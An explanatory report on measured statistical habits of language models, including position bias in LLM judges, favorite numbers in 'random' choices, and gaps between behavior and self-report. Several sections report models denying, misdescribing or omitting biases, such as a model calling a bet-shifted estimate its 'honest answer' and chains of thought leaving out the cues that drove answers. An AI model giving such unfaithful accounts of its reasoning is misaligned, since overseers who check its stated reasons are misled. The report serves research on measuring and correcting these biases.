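# Unreported statistical habits of language models

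## What counts as an unreported habit, and how one is shown

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Over thousands of answers, the models tend to favor the option at the top of a list, certain words and numbers, and job applicants of one sex. Researchers can measure these tendencies quite precisely, but what the models write about themselves is a much less reliable guide to them.

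For example, Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, and asked which candidate was better qualified. The CVs were about equally strong, and neither position in the prompt had better CVs on average, so a model that ignored order would have chosen the first-listed candidate about half the time. The models chose that candidate in 63.5% of some 30,700 decisions. Twenty-one of the 22 favored the first candidate clearly enough to rule out chance, and the other, an early Google reasoning model, favored the second. In their answers, the models wrote at length about which person's qualifications suited the job.

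A single answer doesn't show that a model favors the first candidate in a pair. A model with no leaning would also pick the first about half the time, and the first may really be the better one. The answer can also vary by chance, because a model draws each word from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini repeatedly compared the same pairs of responses. Its verdict never changed on some questions and flipped at a rate of 46% on others.

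A statistical habit is a tendency visible in the distribution of a model's answers over many prompts or samples, but usually not in any single answer. The habit is unreported when it appears in the model's behavior but the model's self-report denies, misdescribes or omits it. A self-report is any output that describes the model's own tendencies, preferences or reasons. Showing an unreported habit requires separate evidence of the habit and of the failure to report it.

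Most of the research calls such a tendency a "bias". *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word descriptively, for a systematic shift in decisions caused by some feature of the input, and so does the rest of this report. A bias in this sense isn't necessarily unfair. Favoring applicants who speak Spanish may be sensible for one job and arbitrary for another, while favoring whoever comes first in the prompt is hard to defend for any job.

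### Where a habit can enter

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The result is a base model, which continues documents and does not yet behave like an assistant. It picks up regularities directly from the corpus. *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models* (Pikuliak, 2024) gives an example from a test of gender stereotypes, in which a model chooses either "soft" or "determined" to fill a gap in a sentence about girls. The older model RoBERTa tended to favor whichever word was more common in English (a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so some of its apparent prejudice was an effect of word frequency.

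Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with fine-tuning on examples, in which the model learns to imitate sample conversations, including their writers' quirks. Preference tuning then pushes the model toward outputs that human raters prefer, or that a reward model (a second model trained to predict such ratings) scores highly. Reinforcement learning, which is also often used for preference tuning, scores the model's attempts and makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a reward model or from a check such as whether a program runs.

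These later stages can amplify a small leaning or create a new one. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews two relevant results. Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching a user's stated view often earn higher preference ratings, so training on those ratings can reward agreement over truth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models only to sound warmer, and the models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points.

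The cleanest way to find which stage of training produced a habit is to run the same test on a base model and on its instruction-tuned (post-trained) version. *JBBQ* (2024), a Japanese test of social bias, makes this comparison possible for option order because the correct answer appears equally often in each of three positions. One Japanese model, LLMJP, picked the first option 73.4% of the time. Its instruction-tuned version almost never did, and picked the third option 78.8% of the time. In another pair, tuning raised the share of first-option picks from 48.3% to 62.8%. In a third pair, of larger models, picks were spread nearly evenly both before and after tuning. So post-training can reverse a position habit, strengthen it or have little effect. For most commercial models, outsiders have no base model to compare, and Rozado leaves open which stage produced the preference for the first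 CV.

Training does not easily remove such habits either. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning scores attempts one at a time, and a single attempt contains no measurable bias to penalize.

### Measuring the behavior

Researchers can expose a habit with a counterfactual pair, two prompts that are identical except for one feature. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected the first version and approved the second. A single flip could be due to random sampling, so evidence of a habit requires more flips in one direction than the other across many pairs. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often.

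The same logic works for answers that are numbers. Betley and colleagues asked models for quantities nobody knows, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend: an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause, an estimate below it to a bad one. A second version of the prompt swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer when the prompt contained no bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. If *p* is the share of answers on the good side, averaged over both versions, then

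bias = 2(*p* − 0.5)

which is 0 for a model that ignores the bet and 1 for a model that always lands on the good side. Averaging over both versions also cancels any pull from merely seeing a number in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, or roughly nine answers in ten on the good side. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

The other behavioral method is to sample a model's answers repeatedly and compare them with a known baseline. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had three models choose between paint colors of similar quality for a child's room, showing each pair in both orders. At temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, each model picked the same position at least 98% of the time within each quality tier, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

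A model that always picks the first option may still prefer one of the options, if that preference is smaller than the advantage of coming first. Yin and colleagues show this with a toy example. Suppose a model values color *a* at 5 and color *b* at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. Without randomness, the first color always wins, by 5.2 to 5.1 when *a* leads and by 5.3 to 5 when *b* leads. With random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 added to the first color's value, *a* wins 62.5% of the time when it leads and *b* wins 87.5% of the time when it leads. Averaged over both orders, *b* wins by 62.5% to 37.5%. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1, eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality tier showed a preference of this kind.

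Position bias, a preference for an option because of where it appears in the prompt, does not affect every comparison. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), LLM judges (language models that grade answers or pick the better of two) saw two identical texts in both orders and could answer "tie", which they did every time. Order began to matter when only one of the texts had citations. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds the effect mainly in choices between options of similar value. Many real comparisons are still affected. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, the judges gave the same verdict after a swap of the two responses only 64.8% of the time on average.

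Chance is the wrong baseline for some habits, since a word may turn up often because the subject requires it. Wu and colleagues therefore define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and ask for comparison with text of similar purpose and audience.

### Measuring the self-report

The simplest approach is to ask the model about the tendency. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked twelve model configurations to predict their own rates on nine behavioral tests. One test measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back, broken down by subject. Across all the tests, predicted and measured rates correlated at 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do with the same questions gave 0.28, so the models showed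 little knowledge specific to themselves.

Questionnaires are about as unreliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' answers to 300 items written about things language models do, such as refusing too readily, with human ratings of the models' behavior. The average correlation was 0.09, but verbosity reached 0.40, so self-reports track some behaviors better than others.

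Asking a model direct questions requires a control, just as testing its behavior does. One study compared Claude's answers to opinion polls with those of people in different countries and found them closest to the answers of Western populations. Pikuliak reexamined the study and found that a dummy model giving every option equal probability matched the populations just as well, with an average similarity of 0.664 against Claude's 0.659. Pikuliak also cautions against assuming that a model can introspect or that its survey answers carry over to other settings.

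A researcher can also ask the model to explain a particular answer, but models easily produce fluent explanations that may have nothing to do with how they chose it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an exchange in which DeepSeek-V3 preferred response B and called response A unhelpful and repetitive. The experimenter then thanked it for preferring A and asked why. The model praised A as focused and clear and criticized B. This lapse was rare, as the model noticed the false attribution in 99 of 100 trials.

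A model's explanation can be correct and still leave out a habit that affected its choice. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell an original machine-learning experiment from a copy with a planted flaw, and each pair was shown in both orders. Models often chose correctly in only one order. When Claude Opus 4.6 did this, the reason it gave for its correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, even though its choice depended on which text came first.

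Finally, a researcher can read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. This shows what the model mentions without a leading question, but it requires a rule for what counts as reporting, since repeating a fact from the prompt is different from citing it as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues build that distinction into a formal test for "unverbalized biases", factors that shift a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. For some commercial models only a summary of the chain of thought is available, and a summary can disclose more than the raw text does. Betley and colleagues found this for Claude Opus 4.8 on the giraffe-type questions, where some summaries attributed an influence to the bet that the raw text never acknowledged.

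### Four ways of not reporting

In the starkest cases, the model denies the habit. In one run of the giraffe question, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million spots, then lowered its estimate to 52.6, 48 and 41 million before giving a final answer of 36 million. In its summarized chain of thought, it called 48 million "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed."

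A single run can't prove a denial false, because an unbiased model might also have arrived at 36 million. Betley and colleagues therefore estimate from the distribution what share of runs the bet must have influenced. They assign that share first to runs where the model admits the influence, then to runs where it mentions a possible bias, then to runs where it says nothing about bias, and to denials only if some of the share is left over. For the Claude models a large part was left over, so many of the denials must have been false. The method can also show honest disclosure. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 often wrote that it should aim for a number on the good side.

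Misdescription means that a model describes its own behavior incorrectly. Betley and colleagues had models score how much they favored each of 100 leisure activities and then, in fresh conversations, pick one of two activities "completely at random" for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's scores correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity, yet the models mostly presented their picks as random. A model can also misreport the size of a tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models rated their own altruism at an average of 77.5% of the scale but made the altruistic choice 65.6% of the time. The twelve-point gap is only a rough measure because ratings and choice rates are different scales.

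When a model doesn't mention a habit, it makes no claim about it that evidence could contradict. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers, all written by one model but randomly labeled with the names of four models, and asked for the best answer to each question. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers labeled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time, where a fair grader would have chosen them 25% of the time. It never mentioned the labels in the text it addressed to the user. The loan decisions from Claude Sonnet 4 show omission in the reasoning itself. In the pair with opposite verdicts, the model treated the same ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern in one case and as outweighed by good credit in the other, and it did not give religion as a reason in either.

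In the mildest case, a model admits to a general limitation without naming the specific habit, and the habit still counts as unreported. Some models in the leisure experiment noted that a language model cannot be perfectly random and then picked an activity anyway. The remark is true, but the friends cannot learn from it that the pick leans toward activities the model rates highly, or which activities those are.

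None of the four outcomes shows by itself that a model is hiding something. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found in 1977 that healthy people sincerely give false reasons for their choices. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar result for models. The researchers showed a model ten options and told it to choose one secretly. No secret choice existed at first, since every run had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state. The model had a choice only once sampling produced one, and its later explanations justified whatever had come up. But as Arcuschin and colleagues note, anyone who relies on stated reasons to check a model's decisions is still missing a factor, whether or not the model is hiding it.

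## Judging answers by their position

Much of the evidence on position bias comes from LLM judges, which now do a good deal of grading that people used to do. Human evaluation is expensive, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) cites early work in which strong judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes software agents that write several candidate patches and have a judge rank them before anyone compiles or runs the code. The judge may also decide whether to accept a patch or send it to a human reviewer. Judges' verdicts can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning too, which is why the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls dealing with position bias crucial for reward design.

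### The order-swap test

To test a judge for position bias, researchers show it the same two answers twice, changing only their order. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins both times.

To find which slot the judge favors, researchers count the pairs in which the first slot won both times and the pairs in which the second slot did. The slot with the larger count is the favored one. Consistency doesn't measure this preference, and *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide to software for such tests, keeps the two measures separate.

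Suppose a judge compares two models' answers to 100 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. The same answer wins both times in 70 pairs, so consistency is 70%. The first slot wins both times in 24 pairs and the second slot in 6, so the judge leans toward the first slot. This is unlikely to be due to chance. If the winning slot in each of those 30 pairs were decided by a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur about once in 700 tries.

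Now suppose that the 70 stable verdicts divide evenly between the models. The table shows how many comparisons X wins under each fixed order.

| Pairs | X always first | X always second |
|---|---|---|
| 35 where X wins in both orders | 35 | 35 |
| 35 where Y wins in both orders | 0 | 0 |
| 24 where the first slot wins | 24 | 0 |
| 6 where the second slot wins | 0 | 6 |
| Total wins for X | 59 | 41 |

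An experimenter who always listed X first would report a 59% win rate for X, and one who always listed it second would report 41%. The 18-point gap comes from subtracting the 6 flips toward the second slot from the 24 toward the first, so it doesn't depend on how the stable verdicts divide. If Y had won 40 of the 70 stable verdicts, X would still have won 54% of comparisons when listed first, despite being the weaker model. A judge with 15 flips toward each slot would also be 70% consistent, but X's win rate would be the same in either order.

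In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a judge compared the reasoning of a newly trained model with that of a baseline. The new model won 45.2% of the time when its reasoning came first and 66.7% when it came second. If the researchers had used only one order, they could have reported either a narrow loss or a two-to-one win, depending on which order they chose.

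### How often order decides, and in which direction

Inconsistency rates vary widely. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the small model Llama 3 8B was inconsistent on 76.2% of sampled answer pairs, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. Eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot responses, averaged 31.4%, and the most stable had a rate of 24.4%. Newer models can do worse on harder comparisons. In a benchmark that @LechMazur posted in April 2026, judges compared two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model flipped in 45% of the pairs where it gave a decisive verdict, and GPT-5.4 flipped in 66%.

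Judges also differ in the slot they favor. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports swap tests on a collection of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders for 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders for one. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second slot, by 273 pairs to 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash split 68 to 38.

The same model can favor one position much more strongly on some tasks than on others. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) gave five models questions with two possible answers. When the question came with a passage containing the correct answer, Gemini 1.5 was right 93.0% of the time with the correct answer first and 90.9% with it second. On pairs of longer answers that people had rated for quality, it picked the better-rated answer 79.1% of the time when that answer came first, but only 49.0% when it came second.

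A third set came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Each pair contained a reply that had persuaded the original poster and a similar one that hadn't. Gemini 1.5 picked the persuasive reply 32.1% of the time when it came first and 80.8% when it came second, and the other four models also picked it more often when it came second. The models saw the replies but not the post they answered, so they had little information to judge by. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from online discussions that the stronger argument tends to come later, as a rebuttal, but they did not test this explanation.

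The number and length of the answers also affect a model's preference for a position. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) asked ten models to pick out their own answer from a set. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no position preference with two answers but favored the last one with three or five. Claude 3 Opus favored the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first. Longer answers strengthened these preferences in all three models.

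To report its position bias accurately, a judge model would have to describe which position it favors and how that bias changes with the task, the number of options and how close the options are in quality.

### When order overrides a preference

Order would do little harm if it only broke ties. Yin and colleagues tested whether it does more than that, using CVs as well as the paint colors described earlier. Their three models were small ones from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. Comparing each model's choices over both orders at temperatures 0 and 1 gave them three classes of preference:

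- A preference for *a* over *b* is robust if the model picks *a* in both orders at temperature 0 and more than half the time at temperature 1.
- It is fragile if position decides the choice at temperature 0, so that each option wins half the time, but *a* wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
- The model is indifferent if position decides at temperature 0 and each option still wins half the time at temperature 1.

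In the toy example, color *b* is worth 5.1 to the model and color *a* is worth 5. This preference is fragile, because at temperature 0 the model picks *a* whenever *a* comes first. Order can therefore make a model choose a strictly inferior option. "Inferior" here refers to the model's own ranking, as measured by repeated sampling, so the claim doesn't depend on which color is really better.

Yin and colleagues found such a hidden preference in eight color comparisons, three of which had a probability below one in a million of arising by chance. The CVs gave similar results, and in one case a model was 1.5 times as likely to choose one CV as the other. However, the researchers had deliberately picked color pairs in which neither color won consistently. The experiment therefore shows that order can override a preference, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

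The models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. GPT-4o-mini favored the first CV only in the best of four quality tiers, while Llama 3 8B did so in the top two. With three options, some models favored the middle one. GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle color in the second-lowest tier at temperature 0. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, split its choices evenly between the first and last colors in one tier.

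Yin and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for why the preference shifts with the quality of the options. A model may compare each option with an implicit standard learned in training, then give the first option extra credit if it is above the standard and mark it down if it is below. They acknowledge that this doesn't readily explain a preference for the middle option.

Yin and colleagues also compared position with gender. They first found each model's favored slot using pairs of CVs with names of the same gender, then ran pairs with one man and one woman. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the favored slot in 93.6% of same-gender pairs and 92.8% of mixed pairs. The figures were 87.6% and 84.3% for Claude 3 Haiku, and 89.2% and 72.3% for Llama 3 8B. The models slightly favored women, with GPT-4o-mini choosing the woman 54.8% of the time at temperature 0, and nearly all the candidates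 chosen from the unfavored slot were women. But gender seldom outweighed position, which Yin and colleagues think may be because developers have worked to reduce gender bias and largely overlooked position bias.

### Letters and places

The options in multiple-choice tests usually have letters, so a model that often answers "A" may favor either the first place or the letter itself. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models could prefer some letters because "A" may appear more often than "D" in English text. When its researchers moved the correct answer through all four places, some models avoided D. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models were avoiding the letter or the last place, because D was always last.

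Separating label preference from position preference requires changing the labels while keeping the options in place. According to Labruna and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues concluded in 2024 that letter preference was the main cause of inconsistency in multiple-choice tests and that position was secondary. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) suggests the opposite for much longer lists. The models it tested chose among up to 160 numbered candidates and favored those near the start. They did so even when the researchers reversed the numbering, so low numbers were not the main reason.

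Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured the combined effect in newer models. They used MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and put the correct answer at the same letter for every question. They repeated the test for each of the four letters and took the gap between a model's best and worst scores. For the small Qwen3-1.7B, the gap reached 56.9 points when the prompt included five sample questions with answers. Across four styles of prompt, the gap ranged from 2.2 to 8.1 points for GPT-5.2 and from 1.5 to 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4. GPT-5.2 had a larger gap in Chinese, at 20.8 points.

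When a model can answer an exam question without guessing, the position of the correct option has little effect on its score. The small gaps in English are therefore compatible with large position effects on closer comparisons, such as GPT-5.4's verdicts on nearly identical stories.

### Where position bias comes from

Language models are transformers, networks of stacked layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token (a word or piece of a word) by mixing in information from other tokens. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) explains that attention depends partly on the tokens' positions, so swapping two answers can change the output even though their content stays the same.

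*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from MIT, analyzes which positions gain from this. The analysis starts with the causal mask, a rule that lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Suppose there are three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can draw on. After one layer, the second token is an equal mix of the first two, and the third is an equal mix of all three. The next layer mixes these again, making the third token 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. The researchers proved that in their model of attention, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text means.

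Positional encoding, the method by which a transformer keeps track of where each token is, can pull the other way. Some encodings make attention weaken with distance, which favors recent text. For one such encoding, the combined influence of a token *x* places back after *t* layers is roughly proportional to

C(*t* + *x*, *x*) · e^(−*mx*)

where *m* sets how fast attention weakens. The first factor counts the routes by which information can travel that distance through the layers, and it grows with *x*. The second factor shrinks with *x*. The product peaks at a distance of about *t*/(e^*m* − 1). If attention halves with each step back, for example, the peak lies about *t* tokens back, so adding layers moves it toward the beginning. The popular rotary encoding, RoPE, sets up the same competition, but with a weaker pull toward recent text.

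Training data also contributes to position bias. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight and give its label. Even when the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, deeper networks favored earlier positions. When the match was always first or last in training, networks with positional encoding did well at both ends of the list and poorly in the middle. This pattern did not appear with the other training data they tried. Large models show the same pattern with long documents, and researchers call it "lost in the middle." In MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, Xinyi Wu, the first author, recommends that developers who know their data is biased fine-tune the model as well as adjust its design.

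*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) revises part of this theory by accounting for how each layer in a real transformer adds its result to what was already there instead of replacing it. In this analysis, the first token need not take over completely. With a realistic, finite number of layers, the beginning and the end often both have the most influence.

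These theories explain which parts of a text a model draws on most, not which option it chooses. Yin and colleagues separate the two. A built-in bias toward early text can't by itself explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 favors the second summary or why Gemini 1.5 prefers different positions in different tasks. Training must account for some of this, since in the Japanese test of social bias described earlier, post-training moved one model's favorite option from the first to the third. Nobody has yet traced a judge's position bias from its training data to its verdicts.

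### Reasoning and what models report

Models seem to rely less on order when they reason before answering exam questions. Li and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step reduced the gap between answer letters in most cases, and they describe models trained for long reasoning as nearly immune. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), switching on Qwen3 4B's thinking mode made its verdicts more robust to every bias tested, including position.

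But reasoning can also make the bias worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* estimated the position bias of four small models with and without a chain of thought, on a scale where 0 means no bias and the sign shows which position the model favors. With reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.17 to 2.63, and Qwen3 8B went from 0.31 to −1.14, so it switched which position it favored. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which varied how much models could reason before answering, found that more reasoning did not reliably reduce cognitive biases.

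The type of question may explain the disagreement. An exam question has a correct answer, and once the model has worked it out, the order of the options no longer matters. A choice between economic gambles depends partly on one's taste for risk, so reasoning may not settle it. The chain of thought might then only justify an option that the model already favored because of its position.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought can give plausible reasons for an answer without mentioning the hidden cue that drove it. One of the cues they tested was a pattern in the order of the options. They tested early models, but as *The Long Road to the Same Answer* recounts, Chen and colleagues later found that reasoning models also mention the hints that influenced them less than half the time.

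The swap test can reveal the same omission in a judge. In the earlier example, Claude Opus 4.6 usually cited the planted flaw in its reasons, even when its choice depended on the order of the answers.

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which researchers asked model judges directly which position they favor and compared the replies with swap tests. A general admission that language models have position bias wouldn't show much self-knowledge, since a model could have learned that from papers. A better test would be to ask Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, which position it favors when comparing summaries, and check whether it predicts the second.

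### What swapping the order can fix

The simplest remedy is to randomize the order. In the example of 100 pairs, this would give X an expected win rate of 50%, halfway between 59% and 41%. Spreading a test's correct answers evenly over the letters helps in the same way. The original test in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* had a roughly even spread, and models' scores on it were very close to their averages over all four placements of the correct answer.

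Randomizing the order of the answers corrects the average but not the individual verdicts. In the example, position would still determine 30 of the 100 verdicts. That may be tolerable in a benchmark, where the errors largely cancel out, but it is much less tolerable in hiring, where one of two candidates loses a job because of the order in which a program listed them.

Judging every pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments, but it identifies the 30 unstable verdicts. The experimenter can send these to a person or count them as ties, but counting them as ties makes differences between models look smaller. If X won 56 of the 70 stable verdicts, or 80%, its overall win rate would be only 71% with each tie counted as half a win. If a judge always picks the first slot, every pair becomes a tie, which hides any weak preference the judge may have. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend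 asking repeatedly at a higher temperature, in both orders, to reveal it.

Averaging over every order takes far more computation as lists get longer, because four options have 24 possible orders and five have 120. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* proposes a way to take a majority vote over different orders with less computation, and a light form of fine-tuning that reduces the bias in a single answer. Training can also reward a judge for giving the same correct verdict in both orders. Warning the judge about its bias or asking it to review its own verdict needs no retraining, and a later section covers how well that works.

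Scoring each answer separately avoids a choice between positions, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that the order in which a scoring guide lists the possible scores also affects the result. Reordering doesn't remove a bias toward a property of the answer itself, such as its length, because the answer has that property in any position.

Contreras found another bias that judges share, which reversing the order doesn't address. When LLM judges rated samples of a model's behavior, their ratings tended to agree with the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. A researcher who used only LLM judges to check a self-report could therefore conclude it was accurate when people would disagree.

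## Favorite numbers and choices that are meant to be random

Requests for random numbers help researchers isolate a model's habits, because no number is a better answer than any other. When a model compares two answers, its choice may instead reflect a real difference in quality. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it switched to 37, which it gave 52% of the time. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of the calls, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time.

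Newer models have similar habits. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Claude 4.6 repeatedly gave the same four-digit PIN, though it could choose any of 10,000. Several models' simulated coin flips were almost fair in one language but heavily favored one side in another.

### Computing the probability of every number

Most researchers study this habit by asking a model for a number many times and counting the answers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, instead computed the probability of every possible answer. This requires open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their next-token probabilities are visible. Ansari prompted the models for a random integer between 1 and *N*, with *N* set to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100.

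A model writes a number as one or more tokens, so the probability of the number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product must also include a stop factor, the probability that the model ends its answer there:

P(*n*) = P(first token) × P(next token, given the first) × … × P(stop)

Suppose a model writes 17 as "1" followed by "7". It begins with "1" half the time. After "1", it stops with probability 0.1 and continues with "7" with probability 0.6. After "17", it stops with probability 0.95. The probability of the answer 1 is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability of 17 is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.285. Leaving out the probability of stopping would give 1 a probability of 0.5, most of which belongs to longer numbers such as 17.

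Many models have separate tokens for a number with and without a space before it, so Ansari computed the probability of each version and added the two. Ansari then rescaled the probabilities of all valid numbers to sum to 1. As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 answers from one small model. Its favorite number had a computed probability of 57.9% and made up 58.7% of the sample.

To measure how far a model is from choosing fairly, Ansari used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. The comparison here is with the uniform distribution, in which each number has probability 1/*N*:

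TV = ½ Σ |P(*n*) − 1/*N*|

Suppose a model choosing from 1 to 5 gives one number a probability of 0.8 and each of the other four 0.05. A fair choice would give each number 0.2, so the favorite is 0.6 too high. The distance from a fair choice is the share of probability that would have to move to other numbers to make the choice fair, which here is 0.6, or 60%. With *N* options, the largest possible distance is 1 − 1/*N*, or 0.8 for five numbers, which occurs when a model always gives the same answer.

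Computing the probabilities matters most for large ranges. In 100 draws from a fair source of numbers from 1 to 100, about 37 of the numbers would never appear, so the measured distance would be about 0.37, although the true distance is 0.

### What post-training does to the choice

Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Ansari gave the base models two sample questions with answers, followed by the real question, and began the tuned models' replies with "Answer: " so both kinds of model had to produce the number at the same point.

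All 15 models' answers became less uniform after tuning. For numbers from 1 to 30, the smallest change was in SmolLM2-1.7B, whose distance from uniform rose from 0.145 to 0.260. The largest was in Google's gemma-3-4b, whose distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966, just below the maximum of 0.967. Its probability of answering 17 rose from slightly under 1/30 in the base version to 0.9996 in the tuned version.

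Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse," meaning that a model's outputs shrink to a few favored answers even though many others would be acceptable. Tuning can replace a base model's favorite with a different one. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favored 17, with a probability of 0.178, but the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993 and almost never chose 17. Across the 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the probability of 17 rose in ten and fell in five.

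The table shows the most common favorite in each range. It covers 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format, and 16 base models. The distances are medians.

| Range | Most common favorite, tuned models | Combinations with that favorite | Distance, base models | Distance, tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 | 30 of 33 | 0.178 | 0.680 |
| 1–10 | 7 | 28 of 33 | 0.190 | 0.736 |
| 1–20 | 14 | 12 of 33 | 0.204 | 0.704 |
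| 1–30 | 17 | 14 of 33 | 0.196 | 0.739 |
| 1–100 | 42 | 13 of 33 | 0.241 | 0.842 |

Above 10, no number is the favorite in as many as half of the combinations. But tuned models avoid the same numbers. They almost never return the lowest or highest number in the range, while base models return these 30% to 60% as often as the average number in between. Tuned models also avoid round numbers. In the range from 1 to 100, they give multiples of 10 almost no probability, while base models give them about 92% of what a uniform choice would. The most common favorite among the base models in that range is 50.

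Jang and colleagues traced the change through the stages of post-training in OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each stage. They used five tasks, such as choosing fairly from five numbers or answering A 70% of the time and B 30%. The average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.411 after preference tuning, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

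The problem seems to come from training a model to follow instructions, not from training it longer. Qwen2.5-Coder, which received trillions more tokens of ordinary pretraining, scored 0.168, close to its base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 0.540.

These comparisons cover small models, and Ansari's largest has 8 billion parameters. Commercial models don't provide enough information for the same calculation. Ansari also switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, so those models' results may not hold for normal use.

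### Comparison with sampling and with people

*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) collected 75,600 answers from six models, using seven languages, three ranges and six temperatures. The most common answers were 3 and 4 in the range from 1 to 5, 5 and 7 from 1 to 10, and 37, 47 and 73 from 1 to 100. The results for the two smaller ranges agree well with Ansari's. In the largest range, however, 37, 47 and 73 led in only nine of Ansari's 33 combinations, while 42 led in 13.

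Raising the temperature did not reliably make answers more random. At 2.0, the highest setting, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 every time when asked in English for a number from 1 to 10, but only 34% of the time when asked in Japanese. Some settings that discard unlikely tokens could also narrow a model's choices, but Ansari found that a common one had little effect at temperature 1, adding a median of 0.035 to the distance from a uniform distribution.

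People have favorite numbers too. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked passersby for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Across their data and three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7. They proposed that people look for a number that seems spontaneous. In their explanation, 0 and 1 are too close to the end of the range, and 5 is the traditional midpoint. Ruling out even numbers and multiples of 3 then leaves only 7.

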